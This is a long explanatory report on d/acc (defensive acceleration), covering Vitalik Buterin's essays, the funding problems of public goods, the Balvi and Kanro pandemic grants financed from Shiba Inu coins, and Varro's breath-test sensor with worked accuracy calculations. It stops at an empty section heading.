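# Funders, accelerators and communities building defensive technology since 2023

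## What d/acc is and why paying for it is difficult

Defensive technologies, such as air disinfection, early detection of pathogens and secure software, mainly help people withstand or prevent harm. Since 2023 a loose set of funders and communities has backed them under the name d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed the name in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and extended the idea in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to build defensive technology faster without giving more power to a central authority.

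The backers include Buterin's own funds, Balvi and Kanro; the London startup investor Entrepreneurs First; the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that gives research grants; and the organizers of Zuzalu and Edge City, "pop-up cities" where several hundred people live and work together for a few weeks or months. Some founders of focused research organizations, temporary teams that each build one shared scientific tool, work on similar problems. These groups fund work in very different ways and expect different things in return, largely because of an old economic problem in which protection can benefit everybody greatly yet earn its seller very little.

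### The idea

Buterin published his first essay a month after the investor Marc Andreessen issued a manifesto for technology and free markets, and days after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's optimism but thought that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. Some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, and some reduce the damage that other technologies do. He did not expect the profit motive alone to lead people to these technologies.

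Before d/acc, writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, had long recommended "differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin told effective altruists that they could see d/acc as a rebranding of that principle with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

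Buterin uses geography to explain why d/acc emphasizes democracy. Switzerland has kept a very decentralized government through centuries of hostile neighbors, and he partly credits its mountains. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest group rules, or to accept a protector who then never leaves. Technology that favors defenders would give everyone some of the protection that mountains gave the Swiss.

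In the 2025 essay, Buterin sharpened the definition by considering what happens when one element is dropped. Without a focus on defense, decentralized technology may prevent one group from ruling the world, but catastrophe and the rise of a self-appointed protector remain likely. Without decentralization, safety depends on authorities who may themselves be the danger; he cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, societies give up large benefits, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gains an advantage.

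Buterin sorts defensive technology by whether it works on matter or on information. He then divides matter by scale, and information by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. That gives four kinds of defense:

- Physical defense deals with large objects and infrastructure. Buterin considers resilient infrastructure even more underrated than missile shields, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the initial blast and radiation. One of his examples is the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected.
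- Biological defense deals with disease. It includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, cheap tests, masks and vaccines. Buterin's target is a system that goes from automatic detection of a new pathogen to a vaccine people can make locally, all within a month.
- Cyber defense covers cases where everyone can identify the attacker, such as a thief who empties a digital wallet. Security chips in phones belong here, and so do zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method by which a person can prove one fact and reveal nothing else. A passport holder could prove her citizenship without disclosing which citizen she is.
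- Information defense covers scams, misinformation and other cases where people dispute who is attacking whom. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Defensive technology has no clear boundary. Buterin admits that he is stretching the word "defense" when he applies it to tools that help well-meaning people reach agreement. Two days after his essay appeared, Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many nuclear-armed countries have described their arsenals as defensive, and that most technologies can serve both attack and protection. Funders have no agreed test for such cases and must settle them one application at a time.

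The 2025 essay also broadened d/acc. Buterin added a second dimension, "survive" and "thrive", because he saw that tools that keep people alive in bad times often improve ordinary life too. Cheap medical imaging may help treat the aftermath of infections and also help connect brains to computers. Solar panels and batteries keep a village lit when the grid fails and lower its bills the rest of the time. This overlap affects funding, since a household that would never pay for resilience alone may get it when buying cheap electricity. The overlap also brings longevity research and neurotechnology into d/acc, which makes it harder to say what d/acc excludes.

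Matt Clifford, co-founder of Entrepreneurs First, introduced a related idea called def/acc. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) keeps the emphasis on defense but drops the requirement of decentralization. Its examples include missile defense and tools governments could use to fight terrorists. Clifford contrasts banning or regulating a dangerous technology, which he calls blunting the spear, with strengthening the shield, and he wants founders to build companies that strengthen the shield.

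Neither version answers every worry about technology. Nielsen's main reservation is about what he calls "recipes for ruin", devices that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make once the knowledge existed. If such recipes exist, he thinks better defenses are only a good start. The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that powerful AI may arrive before the defenses do.

### Why markets supply too little protection

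Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they pay and one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air in a shared building is an example. Suppose one of the ten firms in an office block owns the building. A clean-air system would cost the owner $10,000 a year and save each firm, including the owner, $3,000 a year in sick days. If the owner considers only its own accounts, it won't spend $10,000 to save $3,000, even though the ten firms together would save $30,000. The same problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *b* is the benefit to each user, *c* the cost and *n* the number of users.

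The firms could split the bill at $1,000 each and all gain. But a firm that refuses to contribute breathes the same air as the others and keeps its $1,000. Four firms could pay the whole cost at $2,500 each and still gain $500 apiece, so every firm has a reason to wait and hope that four others will pay.

A landlord can recover the cost of protecting her tenants through the rent because she can keep out people who don't pay. Nobody can do that across a continent, so a network that detects an outbreak early also protects people in countries that never paid for it.

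Nielsen counts safety and security among the public goods that markets have historically undersupplied, and uses the Covid-19 vaccines as his example. He writes that their makers captured almost none of the value they created, though he gives no figure, and that in the long run the world would be better off if they had earned ten times the profit. A dose of vaccine is not a public good in the strict sense, since a company can refuse to sell it and only one person can use it. The example therefore shows that even a patented product with paying customers can return far less to its maker than it gives to everyone else, partly because each vaccinated person may also protect others.

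So Nielsen asked how the market would have to change to make safety profitable, and he found no answer in the first essay. Buterin had urged developers to "build profitable things" while choosing them more carefully. Nielsen saw this as an appeal to values, and such appeals had not fixed undersupply before. Clifford was more hopeful about companies. An investor in startups has to believe that the pursuit of profit will lead technology in the right direction at least some of the time. When Clifford introduced def/acc, he quoted Buterin's passage on the need to choose that direction, but he ended the quotation just before Buterin says that maximizing profit will not lead there automatically.

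Decentralization makes d/acc even harder to fund. A company usually earns money by controlling something that others want, such as a patent, secret code, or a platform that every customer must use. Buterin concedes that d/acc's aim of minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". If a team publishes its vaccine recipe so that any competent laboratory can check and make it, a rival could sell the same vaccine without having paid for the research. Buterin says several of Balvi's grantees run businesses on openly published designs, but he thinks other important projects will need continuing support. He also acknowledges that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary. He regards this as a loss because secrecy reduces public trust and shifts attention to which team wins.

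Buterin's position is in tension with Nielsen's. Larger profits for vaccine makers would draw more companies into the work, but Buterin wants builders to give up the usual ways of securing those profits. If they do, someone other than the customer has to pay.

Buterin takes seriously two complaints about paying for public goods by other means. Governments have used the concept of public goods to justify heavy-handed planning, and the people who hand out the money may reward whatever sounds good, or whoever they know. He has therefore looked for rules that leave less to the judgment of a few insiders. He helped develop one such rule, quadratic funding, in which a common pool tops up private donations and the number of donors counts for more than the size of their gifts. In the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred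 gifts of $1 would therefore receive $10,000, while one with a single gift of $100 would receive $100, though in practice the size of the pool limits the payout.

The results have been mixed. In one round of Gitcoin Grants, a program that applies the method to Ethereum projects, Twitter influencers were among the highest earners, and critics complain that the method becomes a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. Optimism, another blockchain project, uses a small panel to reward work already done, which reduces the influence of popularity but increases that of friendships with the panelists. Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their answers to comparisons the jurors never saw. He describes the search for a funding method as unfinished. For the pandemic money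 that became Balvi, he used a much simpler method. He announced that he would place it personally with help from science advisers, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *vitalik creates usd100m org to fund covid science and relief*.

### Ways of paying

Most of the funding instruments that d/acc's backers use are ordinary. A grant is money for a stated piece of work, with no claim on later profits. Investors call a grant to a company non-dilutive funding because the founders keep all their shares. Prizes can work the same way. Grants suit work whose results nobody can charge for, such as a freely published design for an air filter. Their weakness is that they depend on the donor continuing to give.

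Equity means shares in a company. Investors who buy them gain only if they later sell the shares for more or the company pays out profits, so they have to ask who will buy the product. They might well finance a firm that sells air filters to landlords. Very young companies are hard to price, so many investors use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which they pay now and receive shares at a later funding round. In the simplest case, a $100,000 SAFE becomes about 2 percent of a company that the next investors value at $5 million. An accelerator is a fixed-length program for new companies that typically combines money with advice and introductions. Entrepreneurs First used both shares and a SAFE in its def/acc program.

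A focused research organization (FRO) is meant for work that is too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a startup. It is usually a nonprofit with a full-time team and a fixed end date, set up to produce one tool, dataset or method for others to use.

Organizers of a community event pay for a place and some weeks of shared time rather than for technology, and hope that people who would not otherwise have met start something together. Buterin was pleased that a d/acc day in 2024 got specialists from distant fields interested in each other's work, but he was judging his own event. The returns on an event are also harder to trace than those on a grant or an equity investment.

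### Timeline

Balvi and Zuzalu both existed before Buterin named d/acc in an essay that used them as examples. The name at first described money already spent and people already gathered, so some of what is now called d/acc did not result from the name.

- **January 2022:** Crypto Relief, an Indian Covid fund to which Buterin had given cryptocurrency, sends $100 million to him for projects of his choice, as reported in Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*. He co-founds Balvi to direct the money.
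- **Late March to late May 2023:** About 200 invited people live and work together at Zuzalu, in a marina town in Montenegro, an event that Nijkerk (2023), in *Zuzalu Is 2 Months in Montenegro With Crypto Elites*, covered as it drew to a close.
- **October 6, 2023:** Buterin publishes his own account of the experiment, *Why I Built Zuzalu* (2023).
- **November 27, 2023:** *My techno-optimism* appears and introduces the term d/acc.
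- **May 20, 2024:** Clifford announces a def/acc program at Entrepreneurs First, with September 2 as the last date of entry.
- **November 2024:** Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, includes a one-day d/acc summit, at which Buterin gives a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024).
- **January 5, 2025:** Buterin publishes the sequel. By then Zuzalu has many offshoots, among them Edge City, which has held a gathering in Chiang Mai, Thailand.

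## Balvi and Kanro, the funds built on Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gifts

Balvi and Kanro are philanthropic funds that Buterin set up to pay for scientific research, mostly on Covid and future pandemics. Much of their money comes from Shiba Inu (SHIB), a "meme coin", or cryptocurrency that people buy partly as a joke and partly in the hope that its price will rise. The coin's founder, who used the alias Ryoshi, created it in August 2020 and sent Buterin half of the supply without being asked.

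### From Shiba Inu coins to dollars

In an explanation quoted in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021), Ryoshi presented the gift as a deliberate weakness: Buterin could wreck the coin by selling, but it would grow as long as he didn't. Buterin saw the gift as advertising. In a post summarized in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026), he wrote that the creators wanted to tell buyers he owned half the supply.

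By spring 2021 the coins had a market value of more than $1 billion, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst. To access them, he needed to add two 78-digit numbers. One was on paper in his backpack. The other was in a closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and asked her to read it to him.

He sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's own currency, gave $50 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and then split the rest between CryptoRelief, the Indian Covid fund, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Buterin also destroyed most of his coins, which Malwa's summary does not mention. Unchained and Haig, in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, both put the destroyed share at about 90 percent and CryptoRelief's share at the remaining 10. Those percentages must be rough, because they leave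 nothing for the Future of Life Institute.

Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, started CryptoRelief in April 2021, during India's second wave of Covid. By mid-May it had handed out about $1.4 million in supplies. On May 12 Buterin announced that he had sent CryptoRelief more than 50 trillion SHIB and some other meme coins, worth an estimated $1.2 billion.

That estimate was a paper value, the number of coins multiplied by the latest price. The latest price is only what the next buyer will pay for a small amount. SHIB had few buyers for its size, and news of the gift alone cut its price by a third. Kris Marszalek, head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably raise much less and should sell slowly.

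CryptoRelief sold the 50 trillion coins in seven lots between May and September 2021 for $463 million, CoinMarketCap reported. The average price was about $9.30 per million coins, compared with roughly $24 under the $1.2 billion estimate. The last lot, 10.1 trillion coins, sold for $76.2 million according to AMBCrypto, or about $7.50 per million.

SHIB then surged, and at one point the same 50 trillion coins would have had a market value of $1.6 billion. The fund could not have sold its whole holding at that price either, so the difference of more than $1 billion overstates what it gave up by selling early. Selling early also protected money meant for oxygen and medicine from a coin that could lose a third of its value in a day. Buterin had expected far less, and thought the Future of Life Institute might raise $10 million to $25 million from its half.

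### Why $100 million came back

CryptoRelief found it easier to sell the coins than to spend the proceeds. The Block reported in June 2021 that a company in Dubai sent coins to Wintermute, a London trading firm, which sold them and returned stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. The Dubai company changed the stablecoins into dollars through other trading firms and wired the dollars to charities. Indian law restricts gifts from abroad, so only charities with government approval could receive the money. By then, the company had converted more than $275 million of cryptocurrency into stablecoins and $34 million into dollars, and had donated just over $13 million.

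Nailwal said he was careful mainly for legal reasons. In a statement quoted in Man's World India's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin Gets $100 Million ‘Cashback’ After Donation*, he said he had to be "extra cautious" about each project because the money had come from abroad and he was an Indian citizen. Buterin, who is not Indian, could decide faster, so in January 2022 CryptoRelief sent $100 million in stablecoins back to him. Buterin co-founded Balvi to distribute the money.

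Buterin wanted to complement CryptoRelief's relief work with riskier projects, including vaccine research, testing, air filtration and ventilation. He promised that these would help Indians as well as everyone else. Still, people had celebrated the gift as emergency aid for India, and a large part of it went to research elsewhere. Counting a further $90 million in 2023, CryptoRelief returned $190 million for projects Buterin chose, about 41 percent of what it had earned from his SHIB. Buterin was redirecting his own gift with CryptoRelief's consent, which makes the change easier to defend. But the redirected money would have done little for an Indian patient in 2021, since research takes years to produce benefits, if it produces any.

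### Kanro and the second $100 million

On June 8, 2023, Buterin and Nailwal announced another $100 million for Covid and pandemic work. Blockworks reported that CryptoRelief supplied $90 million and Buterin added $10 million of his own. Buterin wanted to concentrate on long Covid and clean indoor air. Nailwal said that he was happy with the earlier projects but that some needed more money to finish.

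On November 1, 2023, the PolyBio Research Foundation (2023), a US nonprofit that studies chronic illness after infection, announced a $15 million grant from Kanro, which it described as a philanthropic fund that Buterin had established to support scientific research. The timing suggests that Kanro may have handled some of the second $100 million, but the June press reports do not mention Kanro.

Balvi describes itself more narrowly, as a "scientific investment and direct gifting fund" for Covid projects that other funders overlook because they are too early, too unusual or unprofitable, according to BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor's startup*. By these descriptions, Balvi began as a Covid fund and Kanro has a broader scientific purpose. In practice, people mix them up. Varro, a company that makes sensors for airborne pathogens, named Kanro as its funder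 in October 2024, but *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) lists Varro as a Balvi grantee. Owocki co-founded Gitcoin, the funding platform that published the map. PopVax, a vaccine company in Hyderabad, thanked Balvi for support in March 2026, Live Bitcoin News reported, so Kanro did not simply replace Balvi.

Both funds depend on Buterin and support similar work, so it matters little to most grantees which fund their money came from. But anyone totaling the grants needs to distinguish the two, because they could easily count the same money twice or assign all of it to one fund.

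### How the funds choose, and what outsiders can check

Buterin planned to direct Balvi's money himself with advice from scientists, and BetaKit reports that the fund manages the process on his behalf. Some of the people involved are volunteers, and Buterin thanked them in his 2025 essay for commenting on a draft. These sources don't show how much an adviser's objection affects a funding decision or whether applicants compete against each other.

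Grants can come quickly. Buterin announced the first recipients on May 5, 2022, less than four months after he got the $100 million back. That summer Balvi gave about $250,000 to Raven Clean Air Map, a three-person project in Toronto led by the emergency physician Kashif Pirzada. People with carbon dioxide sensors upload their readings to a shared map. Carbon dioxide builds up in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, so a high reading is a sign that visitors are breathing air others have exhaled. Raven had released its desktop version within the previous month and had about 500 users and 900 readings. Many conventional funders would have waited for more evidence of demand.

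Raven also agreed to make its map open source, in keeping with the funds' main condition. Buterin and Nailwal insist on "maximal viable open-source" for whatever they fund. For software, this can mean publishing the code so that others can inspect and adapt it. For university research, it can mean sharing papers and data. BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego* describes a large gift for air research that came with plans for open-access papers and public data.

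The word "viable" leaves room for negotiation, so Balvi can support companies that may need to keep some manufacturing details secret to attract investors, or withhold data to protect patients. But an outsider can't tell from the label alone how much a grantee must publish, or who decides when secrecy is necessary.

Anyone can also look up the date, size and destination of each of the funds' transfers on the blockchain. Buterin published the address of Balvi's wallet in 2022, and he manages the 2023 money from a multi-signature wallet, which requires more than one key to approve a payment. The destination of a transfer is a string of characters, and nobody has to attach a name or purpose to it, so a researcher has to match the transfer with an announcement by Buterin or the recipient to identify the grant. The trail ends once a recipient exchanges the tokens for dollars and moves the money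 to a bank.

CryptoRelief had similar gaps in its reporting. Its transparency page listed bank balances, charges and cryptocurrency holdings, but when DL News looked into the fund, Nailwal had not confirmed which firm was working on the accounts or when he would release audited accounts. Readers can see from the balances how much money remains, but they need audited accounts to learn whether the rest reached patients.

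### The first grants

Balvi's first round came to more than $6.5 million by the count of BlockTempo (2022). Two recipients took most of it.

Balvi gave $2.5 million to the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), a volunteer-founded group that develops openly published vaccines. RaDVaC wanted a vaccine that laboratories around the world could make easily and that would prevent infection as well as severe illness. Some months earlier, it had received $100,000 from another grant program and said it still needed more.

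Balvi gave $3 million to a group of long Covid patients who research their own illness. The group planned to put $2 million of it into a biomedical research fund, with patients choosing the grants. Patients may notice symptoms and questions that other researchers miss, and they have an obvious interest in useful answers. But the second layer of grantmaking makes it harder to trace what Balvi's money funded.

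The remaining $1 million or so supported work on indoor air quality, including upper-room ultraviolet lamps and a project called Active IAQ. Upper-room lamps shine germ-killing light across the space above people's heads. Air circulation carries viruses up into the light and brings cleaner air back down. The lamps must be installed correctly because the ultraviolet light they commonly use can irritate eyes and skin.

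The amounts are better documented than the results. In his 2025 essay, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and wider recognition of the value of clean indoor air, but he didn't tie either to a first-round grant or give trial results. Balvi may have contributed to the growing interest in clean air, or the pandemic alone may explain it. Better evidence would come from a clinical trial of the vaccine and a comparison of infections in similar buildings with and without the lamps.

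### Later grants by field

Long Covid research received some of the largest sums. In 2022 Balvi gave about $15 million to the Long COVID Research Initiative, a group of scientists from several institutions, SortNews reported. The Chan Soon-Shiong Family Foundation also committed money. In 2023 Kanro gave PolyBio $15 million for a second phase of research and trials by the LongCovid Research Consortium, which appears to continue the initiative's work.

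Much of this research tests one hypothesis, that the virus persists in the body after the first illness and keeps causing harm. Buterin finds support for it in studies of wastewater and of "cryptic lineages", unusual versions of the virus that scientists detect in sewage but rarely in ordinary patient samples. These may come from a few people who have carried the virus for many months. If persistence causes most long Covid, drugs that clear the virus should help, and trials can test that directly. But the drugs may fail in a mixed group of patients if persistence explains only some cases, even though they work for a minority. Roughly $30 million is a lot for one donor to put into one hypothesis, though a well-run trial would be informative whether or not the drugs worked.

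Balvi also supported EPIWATCH, a University of New South Wales tool in Australia that searches public information for early signs of disease outbreaks. Local news stories about an unexplained pneumonia, for example, may appear before a government confirms an outbreak. In his essay, Buterin imagines a future in which such searches and sewage monitoring catch new diseases early. Extending the searches to many countries costs little, but rumors and heavy media coverage can produce false alarms, so someone still has to test patients. BetaKit mentioned the grant without giving its size.

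Funding for air projects ranged from about $250,000 for Raven to the $15 million gift in San Diego. The University of Connecticut received $300,000 for a school air-filter initiative, according to the UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools*.

The largest reported sum went to Openwater, a medical device company founded by Mary Lou Jepsen, who had worked at Google X and Meta. Openwater combines infrared imaging with focused ultrasound and hopes to replace several large, costly machines with small devices. An eight-by-eight grid of elements sends out sound waves, with delays timed so that the waves reinforce each other at a chosen point in the body while the power elsewhere stays low.

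Jepsen hopes to use this method to break up tiny clots and clumps of protein. Objects vibrate strongly at particular frequencies, so the right frequency might shatter a clot while sparing the tissue around it. According to a podcast summary from Raydata (2025), Openwater cleared 80 percent of microscopic amyloid plaques in the laboratory and reduced particles from 8 microns across to 4. The smallest blood vessels are about 5 to 10 microns wide, so a 4-micron particle could pass where an 8-micron one might get stuck. This laboratory result does not show that patients would recover, or that the fragments would do no harm elsewhere.

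The same technology can act on the brain. Jepsen (2025), in *Open Source Health*, described wearing an ultrasound headset on stage and stimulating neurons two inches behind her forehead. She felt calm, focused and free of pain. This is weak evidence because she knew when the device was on and had reason to hope it would work. A trial would compare the real device with a dummy that feels the same.

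Openwater fits Buterin's expanded idea of d/acc better than it fits Balvi's original Covid mission. Tiny clots may play a part in long Covid, but Buterin also mentions cancer treatment as a use for Openwater's tools. A cheap, open device could help hospitals that can't afford a scanner, but it would do much less to stop a virus from spreading through a classroom.

The terms of Buterin's funding for Openwater are also unclear. The HackerNoon article *Meet The Open Hardware Startup Backed by $50 Million from Vitalik Buterin* treats the $50 million as already given, in cryptocurrency. Raydata calls it an "offer" to open-source the technology. Pennic (2024), in *Openwater Secures $100M to Tackle Diseases at the Cellular Level*, named five of the company's backers, including Khosla Ventures but not Buterin. The list may have been incomplete, or his money may have been a gift rather than an investment.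 Owocki counts Openwater among Balvi's grantees, so it probably received some money, but he doesn't say how much.

| Recipient | Field | Fund | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openwater | Medical imaging and ultrasound | Balvi | $50 million |
| Long COVID Research Initiative | Long Covid | Balvi | About $15 million |
| PolyBio | Long Covid | Kanro | $15 million |
| UC San Diego | Airborne disease | Balvi | $15 million |
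| Patient researchers | Long Covid | Balvi | $3 million |
| RaDVaC | Vaccines | Balvi | $2.5 million |
| University of Connecticut | School air filters | Balvi | $300,000 |
| Raven Clean Air Map | Ventilation data | Balvi | About $250,000 |

These eight amounts add up to about $101 million, half of which went to Openwater. Long Covid projects received $33 million and air projects about $15.6 million. The table leaves out EPIWATCH, Varro, PopVax and smaller grants, so it doesn't show how the funds divided their whole budget. It also overrepresents organizations that publicize their grants.

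### How much the two funds have given

Owocki says Balvi and Kanro had distributed more than $400 million as of February 2026, but he cites no accounts or list of grants. Elsewhere in the article he attributes the $400 million to Balvi alone and calls all of it biosecurity funding, although his examples include Openwater's medical imaging.

Buterin and Nailwal announced transfers of $100 million in 2022 and $100 million in 2023, half of Owocki's $400 million total. No announcement accounts for the other $200 million. Buterin may have contributed more of his own money since then, and Openwater's $50 million could be an example. Owocki may also have counted promises that Buterin had not yet paid.

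CoinGape's earlier report on Balvi's first grants mentioned sales of more than $400 million worth of SHIB, but those were CryptoRelief's sales, which ended at $463 million. Balvi had received only $100 million by then and had given away a small part of it. Readers comparing the two reports might think that Balvi had already spent $400 million in 2022.

In June 2023, CryptoRelief's website listed about $293 million in cryptocurrency and $20 million in the bank, according to Unchained. If that $313 million still included the $90 million CryptoRelief had just promised Buterin, about $223 million remained for India. This is consistent with Nailwal's statement, reported by Haig, that CryptoRelief still held more than $200 million.

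Subtracting the first $100 million transfer and the remaining $313 million from the $463 million in sales leaves $50 million, a rough estimate of what CryptoRelief had spent on everything else in two years, ignoring fees and gifts from other donors. Reports that it had disbursed "hundreds of millions" are therefore plausible only if they include the money that went back to Buterin.

### Ether for secure hardware and software

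In January 2026 Buterin widened his giving beyond biology. He withdrew 16,384 ether, worth about $45 million, to support open technology over several years, according to Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects*. The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network's development, was then entering what he called a period of "mild austerity". He planned to spend his own money on secure hardware, privacy software and decentralized infrastructure as well as biotechnology.

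ForkLog quoted Buterin as aiming for an open, secure and verifiable "full stack", meaning every layer from the chip to the application. Each layer depends on those beneath it. For example, a hidden flaw in a phone's chip could expose a message before the messaging app encrypts it. One intended recipient, Vensa, is a philanthropic effort to create open silicon, meaning chips whose designs outsiders can inspect. An open design does not prove that a factory made the chip correctly, so Buterin also wants hardware that people can verify.

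The set-aside lost roughly a quarter of its value within weeks, as the average price fell from about $2,750 to $2,035 per ether. Miller (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Sells ETH to Fund Ecosystem Initiatives* that Buterin had sold 17,196 ether for about $35 million by late February. He had sold more coins than he first planned but received $10 million less than the announced value. CryptoRelief's dollar stablecoins had protected Balvi from this kind of loss.

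In March, Particle News reported that Buterin had recently allocated about $40 million to secure hardware, cybersecurity and early pandemic detection, which he described as part of d/acc. This appears to be the same set-aside, given the dates, purposes and amounts, so adding the $45 million, $35 million and $40 million would probably count the same money three times.

### One donor's judgment

A donor who spends his own money can accept a high rate of failure. Suppose a $2.5 million vaccine grant has a one-in-twenty chance of success. On average, it is worth making if success would benefit the public by more than $50 million, and a vaccine that prevents infection in a pandemic would easily do that. A government agency might still refuse because it would have to explain to taxpayers why nineteen in twenty such grants were likely to fail. Balvi doesn't have to justify its failures to taxpayers,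 and its interest in neglected projects gives it a reason to consider work that agencies overlook.

But the calculation depends on estimating the odds, and funders improve their estimates by learning what failed. If Balvi keeps those lessons private, only Buterin and his advisers benefit. Other funders may support the same weak idea again or overlook a promising project that needed a little more time. The funds have been less open about their own choices than they ask their grantees to be. A short public note at the end of each grant on what the team tried and why it stopped would take little work and would not slow the original decision.

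Buterin's central role is also awkward for a program that aims to avoid central control. He can't force anyone to take his money, and open-source results limit his power over a project once its team publishes them. A laboratory that dislikes Balvi could still use a vaccine recipe that Balvi funded. But before publication, he has considerable influence over which ideas get tested. For instance, researchers who doubt that viral persistence explains long Covid would have to look elsewhere for equally enthusiastic support.

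Grantees also face a financial risk. The Shiba Inu windfall happened once, and Buterin's later gifts depend partly on the price of ether and partly on his interests, which have moved from Covid toward medical devices and secure chips. Both could change before a long clinical trial ends. The safest grantees are those with another source of money, such as the long Covid scientists, who have a second foundation, and Openwater, which has investors. RaDVaC gives its vaccine recipe away, so it has no obvious customer to replace the grants when they end.

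## What the pandemic grants produced: an air sensor, a vaccine and clean-air research

Varro, PopVax and two American universities received some of Buterin's larger pandemic grants. Varro, a company in St. Louis, is developing sensors that detect viruses in breath and room air. PopVax, in Hyderabad, has designed a vaccine against Covid and related viruses. The University of California San Diego received $15 million to study airborne disease, and the University of Maryland received $9.4 million for research on air disinfection. Varro's sensor has worked in a small test on people, but neither Varro nor PopVax has announced a product for sale.

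### How Varro's sensor works

In October 2024 Varro announced that it would receive $20 million from Buterin through Kanro. Buterin took no shares in return, but Varro had to make its technology open source. The announcement also gave a total for Balvi and Kanro of $400 million, the same figure Owocki reported sixteen months later.

The sensor began as a tool for Alzheimer's research. John Cirrito and Carla Yuede, professors at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), built it to detect amyloid, a protein that accumulates in patients' brains. According to Riske's *How the brothers behind a St. Louis startup are pioneering technology*, they answered an emergency call from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for new Covid tests in August 2020. They swapped the antibody that binds amyloid for one that binds the coronavirus. Six months before the call, John's brother Tom had founded the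 company that became Varro, which he now runs.

The new antibody is a nanobody, a very small antibody fragment derived from llamas. In *Real-time environmental surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 aerosols*, Puthussery, Ghumra and colleagues (2023) bond nanobodies to a small carbon electrode and put the electrode in a liquid sample. If the sample contains the virus, the nanobodies bind to the spike protein on the virus's surface. The device then raises the voltage in steps from 0 to 1 volt. At about 0.65 volts, tyrosine, one of the building blocks of the spike protein, gives up electrons and causes a peak in the current, which is higher when there is more virus. The device compares the peak with one from a virus-free sample to decide whether the result is positive.

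Many other proteins contain tyrosine, so the voltage alone can't identify a virus. The nanobody holds the target virus at the electrode, and a coating stops other material from sticking there. A PCR test, the laboratory standard, copies the virus's genetic material many times before detecting it. Varro's sensor skips the copying, so it can give a result in less than a minute.

Varro can change what its sensor detects by changing the nanobody. It is building a library of a trillion different nanobodies that it can search for one that binds a new pathogen. Varro estimates in *Research & Development* that it could develop a new sensor in two to four weeks. Riske reports a goal of getting one into the field in four to six weeks. Neither schedule leaves much time for a study with patients.

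### The breath test

WashU researchers built a 3D-printed tube that collects virus from a person's breath and passes it to the sensor. They tried it on six people who had tested positive for Covid by PCR and two who had tested negative. CIDRAP's *New breath test shows promise for rapid COVID-19 detection* reports that two breaths were enough to get the correct result for all eight.

This study shows that the device can work on people, but it is too small to show how often the device fails. A test that missed four in ten infected people would still have about a 5 percent chance of detecting all six infected participants. A test that wrongly flagged half of all uninfected people would clear both uninfected participants a quarter of the time.

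Varro now reports that its test correctly identifies 95.5 percent of infected people (its sensitivity) and 94.4 percent of uninfected people (its specificity). These figures can't come from the eight-person study, where a single miss among the six infected people would have cut sensitivity to 83 percent. Varro gives no sample size. The smallest groups that could produce these percentages are 22 infected people and 18 uninfected people, though the real groups may have been much larger.

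Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 1 in 100 is infected. Of the 100 infected people, the test finds about 96 and misses about 4. It also wrongly flags 5.6 percent of the 9,900 uninfected people, or about 554. That makes 650 positive results, of which only about 15 percent are correct. In symbols, if *p* is the share of people infected, the chance that a positive result is correct is

*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

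A negative result is far more reliable. About 1 in 2,000 people who test negative would be infected, compared with 1 in 100 before the test.

The device's positive results would therefore be more reliable where more of the people tested are infected. Tom Cirrito suggests that airport security staff could test passengers before they board, because the test takes only a minute. If 1 passenger in 100 were infected, the staff would stop nearly six uninfected passengers for every infected one. In a clinic where one in five coughing patients had Covid, about 81 percent of positive results would be correct. Repeating the test on everyone who tested positive would remove most false alarms if the errors were random, but something in a person's breath that caused one false alarm might cause another.

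Even this calculation may overstate or understate the device's performance, because Varro says the accuracy figure is for distinguishing Covid from other respiratory viruses. So the comparison group may have been people with flu or colds rather than healthy travelers.

Specificity matters more than sensitivity when few people are infected. ContagionLive's *FDA Authorizes First COVID-19 Diagnostic Breath Test* describes a rival breath test from InspectIR, which looks for five chemicals rather than for the virus. Its sensitivity was lower than Varro's, at 91.2 percent, but its specificity was 99.3 percent. In the same crowd of 10,000, it would find 91 infected people and wrongly flag about 69 others, so 57 percent of its positive results would be correct.

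### What Kanro's money added

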